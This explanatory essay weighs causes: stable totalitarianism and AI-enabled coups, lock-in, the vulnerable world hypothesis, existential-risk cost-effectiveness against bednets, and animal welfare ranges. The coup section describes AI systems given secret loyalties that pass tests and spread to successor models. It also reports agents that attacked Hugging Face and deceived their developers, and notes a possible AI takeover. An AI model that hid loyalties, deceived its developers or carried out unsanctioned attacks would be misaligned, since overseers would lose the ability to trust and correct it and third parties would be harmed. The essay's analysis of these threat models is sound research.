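The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that, since the Second World War, military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. If a regime faced the same risk of collapse every year and lasted 23 years on average, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be e^(−1000/23), or less than one in a billion billion. If the average were 200 years, the chance would still be 0.7 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need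 a yearly risk of collapse of about 1 in 1,400, and to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, about 1 in 1.4 billion.

This is strong evidence that no regime of the kinds that have existed so far would last a thousand years. It is weaker evidence about a world state, because every dictatorship in the data had neighbours and mortal rulers, and needed people to carry out its orders. Most were also authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and Caplan thinks authoritarian governments have usually lasted longer.

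Milan Svolik, another political scientist, studied dictators who were forced out between 1946 and 2008. He found that about two thirds lost power in coups by insiders, and about a tenth in popular uprisings. The greatest threat to dictators has therefore come from soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

### Rule without soldiers or officials

In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power from Gorbachev. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide, because a leader with enough capable AI systems would no longer need so many people to cooperate.

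80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Hadshar wrote in 2025, describes three ways to get control of military AI:

- A government could train the systems to obey its leader instead of the law.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. They would behave normally in tests and pass the same loyalty to the models they helped to build.
- A company or country far ahead in hacking could take over another country's systems or disable them.

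Seizing a country would not require every soldier to be a machine since, as Hadshar points out, a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stood aside. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies have strong reasons to test autonomous weapons before relying on them.

OpenAI's delay in noticing the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows that a leading company can miss coordinated misbehaviour by its own systems, although nobody had given these agents a secret loyalty. The attack also gives anyone plotting a coup a reason to hesitate, because agents that deceive their developers might deceive a dictator too. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* thought an attempted coup would make it easier for AI itself to take over, since the plotters would have to trust their systems and could not easily use people to check them.

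A group that seized one government would still be far from ruling the world. 80,000 Hours suggests that a country with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow all the others. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while other countries grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of world output after about 25 years. Other countries could use those years to copy the technology, form alliances or threaten war, and several have nuclear weapons. The scenario is much more plausible if AI research speeds up so sharply that the leader gains its advantage before others can react.

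### Could anything keep it in place for ever?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described that argument's treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote a more detailed argument, *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), where AGI means AI that can do any mental work a person can.

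Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because people die, and their successors misunderstand those aims or disagree with them. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an institution run by AI could store complicated aims digitally, keep copies in many places and correct errors. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, and the system restores every copy every year to match the majority. With three copies, a majority would go wrong in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, this would happen about once in 2 billion years. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then disturb the institution.

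The regime's subjects would find it hard to deliberately bring it down. In an automated economy, a strike would not hurt the rulers, and an uprising would face machines that don't change sides. If the regime ruled everywhere, there would be no foreign power to help.

The calculation about copies covers only damage to the stored aims, and there are other reasons to doubt that a regime could last so long. An AI system would have to apply a dead ruler's wishes to situations the ruler never imagined, and courts have argued for centuries about what even short constitutions mean. If a ruler's mind can be copied, the regime could preserve the copy and consult it, but a mind that keeps learning may change its views. The rulers would also have to solve the alignment problem, for which researchers have no reliable solution. Settlements many light-years away could rebel long before the centre heard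 about it, unless the regime banned settlement or sent loyal machines to every star.

A permanent totalitarian state might also be less repressive than people fear, because rulers whose position was completely secure would have little practical reason to torture dissidents or ban free speech. They might let everyone live in comfort. That would be much better than Orwell's future, but people would still have no power to change the system and, as in Greaves's case of secret lock-in, might not know they had none.

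A comment in the forum thread *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* fairly criticises effective altruists' writing on the subject as much less thorough than their usual work. Finnveden and his co-authors show how a regime could remove the known causes of collapse, but nobody can rule out unknown causes for a billion years. But advocates don't need that much certainty, because if a world tyranny had a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, and its future were worth nothing, its arrival would still reduce the expected value of the future by about a tenth.

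### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The powers that could make a tyranny permanent might also prevent other catastrophes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. No government could have kept such a simple method secret or removed all the materials, and explosions would have destroyed many cities.

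Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. If one person in a million would do this, that is about 8,000 people today.

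Stopping all of them would take extraordinary policing. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If the danger were instead a new weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, watching citizens would not help, and might make war more likely by strengthening rival governments. The world would need an institution that could force states to disarm. A germ that any one person could make and release might require both surveillance and a way to compel states, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

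Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He also doesn't say whether the world should build these powers. He warns that if people with a harmful ideology took control of a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Heavy surveillance might also anger people and so create more of the attackers it was meant to stop.

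Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could probably recover from either. Someone who cares most about the long-term future would therefore have little reason to accept a serious chance of permanent tyranny to prevent them. The argument for a world government is much stronger if the black ball could cause extinction, a case Bostrom treats as a separate version of the hypothesis.

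Caplan's figures imply that merging all countries into one would raise the probability of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points. As a rough comparison, if every such tyranny were permanent and as bad as extinction, a world government would be worth having only if it removed more than 25 points of other existential risk over the same period. If Ord's risk of one in six per century continued for ten centuries, it would add up to 84 per cent, and removing a third of it would be enough. If the danger would end after this century anyway, the total is about 17 per cent, and even a world government that removed all of it would not be worth having.

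Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he warns on Econlib that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophic risks could help bring about a greater one. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faced a grave danger only they could end.

Narrower measures avoid much of this conflict. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own machines. Such rules would not protect against every black ball, but they would be far less useful to a future tyrant than a system that makes everyone wear a camera.

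### Who works on this, and what could they do?

Many organisations defend elections, courts and a free press. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* gives a very uncertain estimate of $10 million to $100 million for spending on this related work, and identifies nobody who works only on stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to prevent extreme AI-enabled concentrations of power, many of them part-time. In September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

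Ordinary support for democracy still helps, because a country with independent courts and an alert press is harder to seize. But most of it relies on rulers needing voters, workers and soldiers. The specialised work is about what would restrain rulers if they didn't need those people. Its proposals include training AI systems to follow the law, having outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and protecting staff who report a plot. Governments could also give legislatures and auditors access to the same AI systems presidents and company heads use, and build data centres in several democracies.

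No one has tested these safeguards against a serious attempt to seize power, and the people in charge might switch them off. The safeguards are still more promising than trying to remove a totalitarian regime once it exists. Past regimes fell through war, resistance or failed succession, which donors can rarely influence and which AI might prevent.

The work can also backfire. A detailed account of how to stage a coup may be most useful to someone planning one, and warnings that a rival is about to seize power can persuade others to seize it first. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but for these reasons it advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly.

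Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that specialists also disagree about whom to restrain, with some mainly fearing the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Giving officials more control over companies protects against the first danger but can increase the second. Independent checks of AI systems for secret loyalties would make a coup harder for either, and would also help detect systems with hidden goals of their own.

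## Does reducing existential risk outrank global health?

Protection from existential catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it funded a $10 billion programme that brought benefits worth $100 billion, spread evenly across the world, Americans would receive only about $4 billion. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would turn the programme down.

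Most of the people who might benefit from reducing existential risk don't exist yet, so they can't vote, lobby or buy protection. A company that made extinction slightly less likely couldn't charge people born in 2200 for it.

People also find it hard to take seriously something that has never happened. 80,000 Hours describes a survey in which over 30 per cent of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Answers to such questions can change enormously with the wording, but people who really believe the risk is that low will not ask politicians to reduce it.

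These reasons suggest that governments spend too little, but they don't show that any particular project would work. Governments do sometimes provide global public goods. They eradicated smallpox, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Global health suffers from similar neglect, because a child at risk of malaria has no money and no vote in the countries that give aid. GiveWell (2026) reports that more than 4 million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. It calculates that 87.5 per cent of these deaths, about 3.8 million a year, would not happen at the death rates of rich countries. Spread over a century, the 300 million expected deaths from extinction in 80,000 Hours' example come to 3 million a year. If only these deaths count, the two problems are about the same size. The ranking then depends on how much a donor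 can achieve and how much weight future generations get.

### Nobody can count averted catastrophes

Tractability is the weakest part of the case for prioritising existential risk. Suppose a programme halves the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years rises from 90 to 95 per cent, so funders would learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked from 50 years without one. They could check whether laboratories had adopted a new safety rule but would still have to guess how much the rule had lowered the risk.

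Researchers usually express these guesses in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk reduction per billion dollars. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, a figure nobody has measured. That would reduce the risk by 0.1 basis points on their estimate of its size, and by 10 basis points on Ord's.

Some figures in circulation are what a funder would be willing to pay, not estimates of what reducing risk would cost. For example, effective altruists have discussed a fund that would aim to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of reduction in existential risk. With 8 billion people alive, that is $125 to $1,250 per expected life saved. This is much less than saving a life with bednets costs, but it doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk for that money.

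### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, with average costs for the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024.

| Charity | Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved | GiveWell's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
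| New Incentives | Cash for bringing infants to be vaccinated | $146 per infant | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Insecticide-treated nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |

A $6 net does not save a life for $6, because most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) sets out the calculation for Uganda. A grant of $1 million puts about 45,000 more children under five under nets, and each net protects them for about two years. Without nets, 0.64 per cent of these children would die each year from malaria and associated causes. Nets prevent about 51 per cent of those deaths:

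**45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51 = 294 deaths averted, or about $3,400 each**

GiveWell then makes further adjustments, mainly for the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets, and arrives at about $5,000.

The estimate of how well nets work comes mainly from a 2018 review of 23 randomised trials, which found that distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45 per cent. *Essential interventions for child health* cites an older review of trials that measured deaths. In those older trials, nets reduced child mortality from all causes by 18 per cent and saved about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 7.7). GiveWell's figures for Uganda imply a lower estimate of 3.3.

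GiveWell relies on judgement too. It assumes that for every death attributed to malaria, the disease indirectly causes another 0.75. Between 25 and 40 per cent of the benefit in its model comes from higher earnings later in life, not from deaths averted. The evidence for higher earnings comes from two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns, and GiveWell cuts their combined result by 70 per cent because it doubts their quality. Even so, its estimates for different places range only from about $3,000 to $8,000 per death averted, whereas the two estimates of AI risk above differ by a factor of 100.

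### What would a billion dollars have to achieve?

For a population of 8.2 billion, one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk equals 820,000 expected deaths. If $1 billion removes one basis point, saving a life costs about $1,220, less than a quarter of the cost with bednets. The expected number of lives saved per dollar is proportional to the assumed reduction in risk.

| Risk removed by $1 billion | Expected deaths averted | Cost per life |
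|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 8.2 million | $122 |
| 1 basis point | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 0.22 basis points | 180,000 | $5,500 |
| 0.1 basis points | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.01 basis points | 8,200 | $122,000 |

Even if future generations count for nothing, work on existential risk is therefore as cost-effective as bednets if each billion dollars reduces the risk by about 0.22 basis points. Greaves and MacAskill assume a smaller reduction, but under Ord's estimate of the danger, the same work would far exceed this threshold.

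This calculation favors existential risk reduction in some respects. It assumes the catastrophe would happen today. If half the people now alive died of other causes first, the cost per life would double. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, although a permanent dictatorship might kill nobody. Finally, it values all lives equally, while GiveWell assigns a weight of 116 to the death of a child under five from malaria and 73 to the death of someone older. With those weights, $1,220 per life is equivalent to about $1,940 per young child, and the break-even point rises to about 0.35 basis points.

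The calculation also leaves out future generations and the smaller disasters that the same work might prevent. If a billion dollars reduces existential risk by 0.01 basis points, saving the life of someone alive today this way costs 22 times as much as with bednets. A donor could still prefer work on existential risk if they thought extinction, including the loss of all later generations, was more than 22 times as bad as the deaths alone. Bostrom's estimates of future lives would easily justify that judgement, but only if humanity would survive later dangers.

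### Biosecurity and public budgets

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) compares preventing extinction by biological weapons with ordinary biosecurity work. It finds that reducing extinction risk can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative estimates, if the comparison counts future generations.

The result is very different if only present lives count. Assuming again that $250 billion would lower the risk by 1 per cent of its existing level, Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics implies that the spending would avert about 2.7 million expected deaths, at $91,000 each. With the tournament experts' estimate of 1 per cent, the cost rises to about $305,000 per death. These costs are between 17 and 55 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. However, the effect of the $250 billion is a guess, and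 cheaper measures such as respirator stockpiles might achieve more per dollar. The figures also omit the deaths that better biosecurity would prevent in pandemics too small to threaten humanity's survival.

Governments routinely pay far more than this to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk, without appealing to the distant future. They also think the argument from the far future is a poor basis for policy in a democracy, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

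American government agencies commonly treat a policy that prevents one expected death as worth roughly $10 million. A set of measures that cost $400 billion and lowered the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion, or more than eight times the cost. Worldwide, it would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $49,000 each. The same measures could therefore be an excellent use of American taxes but a poor use of a donation that could instead save a life for every $5,500 spent on bednets.

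In this example, the United States would gain even if it paid the entire bill, so free-riding would not explain a refusal to pay. A better explanation would be that voters and officials doubted the danger or the proposed remedy. Advocates would then need to answer those doubts as well as call for international cooperation.

### Counting the next few generations

In 2023 Rethink Priorities modelled a position between counting only people alive today and counting the whole future. The model valued people's lives equally over the next 120 to 180 years, long enough to include our grandchildren and perhaps our great-great-grandchildren. In valuing the prevention of catastrophe, it gave no weight to people living after that period or to animals.

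The model has twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Each scenario specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that this effect is good, and how much risk a successful project removes. A project that backfires raises the risk by some fraction of what success would have removed.

For example, suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of having an effect, and a 55 per cent chance that any effect is good. A good effect would reduce existential risk by 4 basis points per billion dollars, and a bad one would increase it by 1.4. The expected reduction is then 0.90 × (0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1.4), or about 1.4 basis points per billion dollars.

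The table's last column gives the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness.

| Scenario | Chance of an effect | Chance the effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if successful | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
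| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Rethink Priorities considered scenarios 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible, and 10 to 12 implausible.

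Bednets averted 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. The results for the animal programmes depended heavily on welfare ranges, which compare how good or bad life can be for an animal and for a human. The model used two sets of ranges, one close to Rethink Priorities' own estimates and one much lower.

| Animal programme | DALYs per $1,000, higher welfare ranges | DALYs per $1,000, lower welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
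| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,132 | 73 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |

Because these figures are so imprecise, Rethink Priorities treated two options as competitive unless one was at least ten times as good as the other. In most scenarios, removing one basis point per billion dollars averts a little under 120 DALYs per $1,000. Ten times the bednet figure is 191 DALYs per $1,000, so a project needs to remove roughly 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be clearly better than bednets. Scenarios 4 and 5 are almost exactly at this threshold. Scenarios 1 to 3 are competitive with bednets, though scenario 1 is slightly worse than them. Scenarios 6 to 9 are about 20 to 44 times as good as bednets.

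With the higher welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns beat all of the first nine scenarios. With the lower ranges, they are still competitive with every project that removes 3.5 basis points or less.

The model shows which assumptions matter, but not which scenario is true. It assumes that every existential risk project does more good than harm on average, and that even the pessimistic ones have a 20 per cent chance of changing the risk at all, though real projects may do worse. It also leaves out diminishing returns and assumes that money for global health and animal welfare carries little danger of harm.

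### Donors who dislike risk

Many donors would rather be confident that their money helps than maximise expected value. In scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12, the project has an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing, an 11 per cent chance of helping and a 9 per cent chance of doing harm. If helping were worth 100 and harm −50, the expected value would be 11 − 4.5 = 6.5. A donor who gave harm three times as much weight would get 11 − 13.5 = −2.5, and would prefer not to fund the project.

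Rethink Priorities used more sophisticated versions of this idea. In one, donors dislike the chance that their own money will achieve nothing or cause a catastrophe. Even a slight aversion gives a negative value to every project that has a 45 per cent chance of raising the risk if it has an effect. This rules out seven of the twelve scenarios. Projects with a 90 per cent chance of doing good if they have an effect still have a positive value under a small or moderate aversion, but most of the plausible ones are then less than ten times as good as bednets.

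That standard is very demanding, because almost no donation will avert a catastrophe. Another version therefore credits donors for lowering the probability of one and penalises the chance that they raise it. The reliable projects in scenarios 4, 6 and 7 keep a high value. At the stronger level of aversion that Rethink Priorities tested, only scenarios 6 and 7, out of the first nine, beat bednets.

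Other donors mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, whoever causes or prevents them. Extinction is among those outcomes, so these donors' caution makes work on existential risk look better. Bednets are still competitive with several of the more plausible existential risk projects.

The third attitude fits better with an impartial concern for others, because the people who survive have no reason to care whose money saved them. Donors who fear wasting their money could treat their gift as part of a larger fund that supports many projects, although pooling gives less protection if the projects share a mistaken assumption.

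### The case for global health

Supporters of global health can point out that they learn from their mistakes. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how its staff compared nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell found fewer infections and child deaths where net campaigns were recent, and hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

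In the same data, more than 80 per cent of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, but about 50 per cent did two years later and perhaps 20 per cent after three. GiveWell therefore decided to pay for new nets every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces with many malaria deaths. It expects the whole grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

Nobody can correct a programme against extinction in this way. Donors who choose the project with the highest estimate are also likely to choose an overestimated one. If only one in ten projects estimated to remove a basis point of extinction risk per billion dollars does so, and the rest achieve nothing, the average cost per life is $12,200 and bednets are the better choice. Weak evidence is a reason to lower an estimate, but setting it to zero whenever there is no trial would rule out work on every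 unprecedented danger, however serious.

A different reply appeals to duties to people in need now. *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment*, from The Life You Can Save, presents a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer as central to the organization's work. You see a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child, but you would ruin your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you should save the child. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also help children dying abroad.

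The argument supports funding bednets over buying luxuries more clearly than it supports funding bednets over preventing pandemics, which would also save lives. A bednet donor does not rescue an identified child either, since nobody learns which of the protected children would have died. Global health has a stronger claim if the worst off deserve priority. A child who dies of malaria at two has had very little life, and the family is probably among the poorest in the world. Someone who gives extra weight to such people could reasonably choose bednets even when they cost somewhat more per life saved.

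Saving children's lives may also help in the long run, since some of them may become scientists or officials who prevent catastrophes. But it may also make the world richer, and a richer world may develop dangerous technology sooner. It would be a surprising coincidence if the best way to save children this year were also the best way to protect humanity for centuries. The same doubt applies to the claim that work on existential risk is the cheapest way to save lives today, since the people who make this claim mostly chose that work for its effect on the future.

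Both causes face diminishing returns. In an example from GiveWell (2021), the first $1 million buys nets for the areas with the most malaria, at $5,000 per life saved, and the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, at $8,000 per life saved. GiveWell expects to direct close to $1 billion, or more, in 2026, and its staff generally expect the cost of saving a life to rise over time.

Returns may fall faster for existential risk because the same amount of new money increases its smaller budget by a larger proportion. If returns are logarithmic and an extra $1 billion would remove one basis point of risk at today's level of spending, the effect falls to 0.22 basis points once spending reaches about four and a half times that level. At that point, a donor who counted only present lives would switch to bednets if they still cost $5,500 per life saved. One who thought extinction a hundred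 times as bad as the deaths alone would not switch until spending reached about 450 times today's level.

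## Does reducing existential risk outrank animal welfare, and why do funders divide their money?

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model ranked campaigns for cage-free hens above most existential risk projects only when it used the higher set of welfare ranges. The model also left out the animals that would live alongside people in the future. The ranking therefore depends on how much animals can feel and on what a long human future would be like for animals.

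### Farms and campaigns

Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Open Philanthropy counted about 15 billion meat chickens alive at any time, about 7 billion hens in battery cages and more than 70 billion farmed fish. Shrimp farms raise about 440 billion shrimp a year, according to EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund*.

A typical battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of printing paper. In a cage-free barn, a hen can walk, perch and spread its wings, though the barn may still be crowded. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which sorts pain into four levels, estimates that moving a hen from a cage to such a barn spares it at least 275 hours of pain at the second-highest level.

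Campaigners ask a supermarket or restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, and threaten bad publicity if it refuses. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that companies had kept 89 per cent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. That count comes from the campaigners, but the share of American hens outside cages did rise from about one in eight in 2016 to about two in five in 2024. State laws caused part of the rise. Companies have done much worse on pledges about meat chickens, because these require slower-growing breeds and more space, which raise the cost of every bird.

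The successes have been cheap. The EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) reports that a grant of $28,500 helped ban cages for 270,000 hens in Slovenia. That is about 11 cents a hen if the grant alone caused the ban, and more if others contributed or a ban would have come later anyway. Another $290,000 paid to launch campaigns that won promises covering billions of shrimp from six European retailers.

Nobody yet knows how much the shrimp will benefit. In March 2025 the fund paid $117,000 for a trial of whether chilling shrimp in an ice slurry, one method of slaughter, stuns them on a farm in a hot climate.

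### How Rethink Priorities estimates a welfare range

Nobody can measure a hen's pain directly, so the researchers, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, work from animals' behaviour and biology.

They first estimate the probability that a species is sentient, meaning that it feels anything at all. They search published studies for signs such as nerve cells that respond to injury, or a willingness to give up food to avoid a shock. The evidence is often mixed. In one experiment, prawns rubbed an antenna after researchers dabbed it with acid, and rubbed it less if they had first received an anaesthetic. Another team saw no such reaction in similar tests on other crustaceans. In the 2023 model, hens have about a 90 per cent chance of being sentient and shrimp about 40 per cent.

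The researchers then ask how strong the animal's feelings could be if it is sentient. They check for about 90 traits, including play, anxious behaviour and the ability to learn from a bad experience. For example, lame chickens eat more feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do, which suggests that lameness hurts and they want relief.

No accepted theory turns a list of traits into an intensity of feeling, so the researchers use several models. One adds up the traits, one concentrates on those closest to pleasure and pain, and one compares numbers of neurons. Another allows for the possibility that an animal with a simple mind feels pain more intensely, because it has nothing else to think about. A computer draws thousands of values from the models and pools them. Multiplying by the probability of sentience gives the final figure. With the average values in the 2023 model:

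**Hen: 0.90 × 0.29 = 0.26**

**Shrimp: 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.18**

Rethink Priorities' main results, also from 2023, show wide uncertainty. The figures are scaled so that a human scores 1, and they already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
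| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

A chicken's median of 0.332 means that the range between the worst and best a chicken can feel is about a third as wide as a human's, not that a chicken's life is worth a third of a person's. To value a campaign, an analyst also needs to know how far along that range it moves each bird, and for how long. If leaving a cage raises a hen's welfare by a tenth of its range for a year, then 1,000 hens gain 1,000 × 0.332 × 0.10 ≈ 33 human-equivalent years.

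### Are the ranges too high?

Many people find these numbers hard to believe. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a range based only on neuron counts would be about 1/400, far below the median. But an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and few people conclude from this that elephants feel three times as much.

A better criticism is that ignorance about an animal raises its average. In the 2023 model, a sentient shrimp has an average welfare range of 0.44 and a sentient hen 0.29, though hardly anyone thinks shrimp feel more than hens do. Researchers know so little about shrimp that the values for them run as high as 2, while those for hens stop at 1. A few extreme values then raise the shrimp average. The model's final figure for shrimp, 0.18, is about six times the median in the table.

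The average also depends on the unit. Suppose a hen's range is equally likely to be 1 per cent of a person's or the same as a person's. In human units, the hen's range averages (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505 of a person's. In hen units, a person's range is either 100 times a hen's or equal to it, which averages 50.5, so a hen's range is about 0.02 of a person's. The same beliefs therefore give answers that differ by a factor of about 25. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, called this a version of the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in probability theory. Using human units favours animals, though it seems natural because we know human pain at first hand.

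Adding up very small amounts of feeling can also make it hard to tell whether an intervention raises total welfare. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked readers of *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* what they would want to know before giving away $20 million. Vasco Grilo wanted research on soil animals and microorganisms, because he thinks effects on them may outweigh everything else an intervention does. He therefore doesn't know whether stunning shrimp raises or lowers total welfare, even assuming it helps the shrimp.

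Alfredo Parra replied that such suffering may be like pinpricks, and that he would not spend money on preventing any number of pinpricks while people are being tortured. Grilo answered that it seems better to prevent two hours of pain at 99.9 per cent of some intensity than one hour at full intensity. If we repeat that step often enough, we end up preventing a vast stretch of faint discomfort instead of an hour of agony. Parra thinks this reasoning fails because pain may change in kind as it intensifies, as water does when it boils. The dispute matters more for shrimp than for caged hens, because the case for shrimp relies on huge numbers and small probabilities.

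### Would animals be better off if humanity survived?

Once animals count, the number of future human lives no longer shows by itself how good survival would be. Suppose that 8 billion people score 0.4 on average, on a scale where 1 is the best human life and 0 is neutral. Suppose that 22 billion meat chickens and caged hens live at −0.4 of their range, and that 220 billion farmed shrimp, about half a year's production, live at −0.1. With the average ranges from the 2023 model, in billions:

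**People: 8 × 0.4 = 3.2**

**Chickens: 22 × 0.26 × (−0.4) = −2.3**

**Shrimp: 220 × 0.18 × (−0.1) = −4.0**

The total is −3.1. If welfare ranges are closer to 0.02 for hens and 0.002 for shrimp, as in the lower set, the total is about +3.0. The scores for how well each group lives are invented, but the example shows that whether the total is positive or negative can depend on the welfare ranges. The total turns negative more easily for people with suffering-focused views.

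Animal farming today may be a poor guide to the future. Farmers killed more than ten times as many chickens in 2022 as in 1961, and if that growth continued for centuries, the number killed would be far higher. But raising animals wastes most of the calories in their feed, so settlers on another planet, where feed would be expensive, would have good reason to eat something else. People may also come to care more about animals, as many already do about caged hens.

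Human extinction would end factory farming but not all animal suffering. By one common estimate, about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any moment, and many wild animals produce thousands of young, most of which die within days. If those animals suffer, human extinction would remove the only species that might one day learn to help them. But people might never try, or might take wildlife to other planets and increase the suffering. Cities and farms also take up land where wild animals would otherwise live, which is good if those animals' lives are mostly bad and harmful if they are mostly good.

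The hazards also differ in how they would affect animals. An engineered virus that killed only people would end factory farming, whereas a nuclear winter or mirror bacteria would kill animals as well as people. A permanent dictatorship might keep factory farms running indefinitely.

### If AI goes well for people

In a comment on Clatterbuck and colleagues' post, Kevin Xia asked how likely it is that a world where AI goes well for people also goes well for other sentient beings. If it is very likely, ordinary AI safety work may be the best way to help animals. If not, donors who care about animals should fund work aimed directly at helping animals.

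Optimists expect advanced AI to make meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from farms, so that people could give up factory farming and still eat the meat they enjoy. Pessimists point out that farmers already use cameras and software to manage animals in large sheds, and that better AI could make crowding more profitable. An AI that does what people want may also give chickens' welfare as little weight as people do. If such values became locked in, later generations could not correct them.

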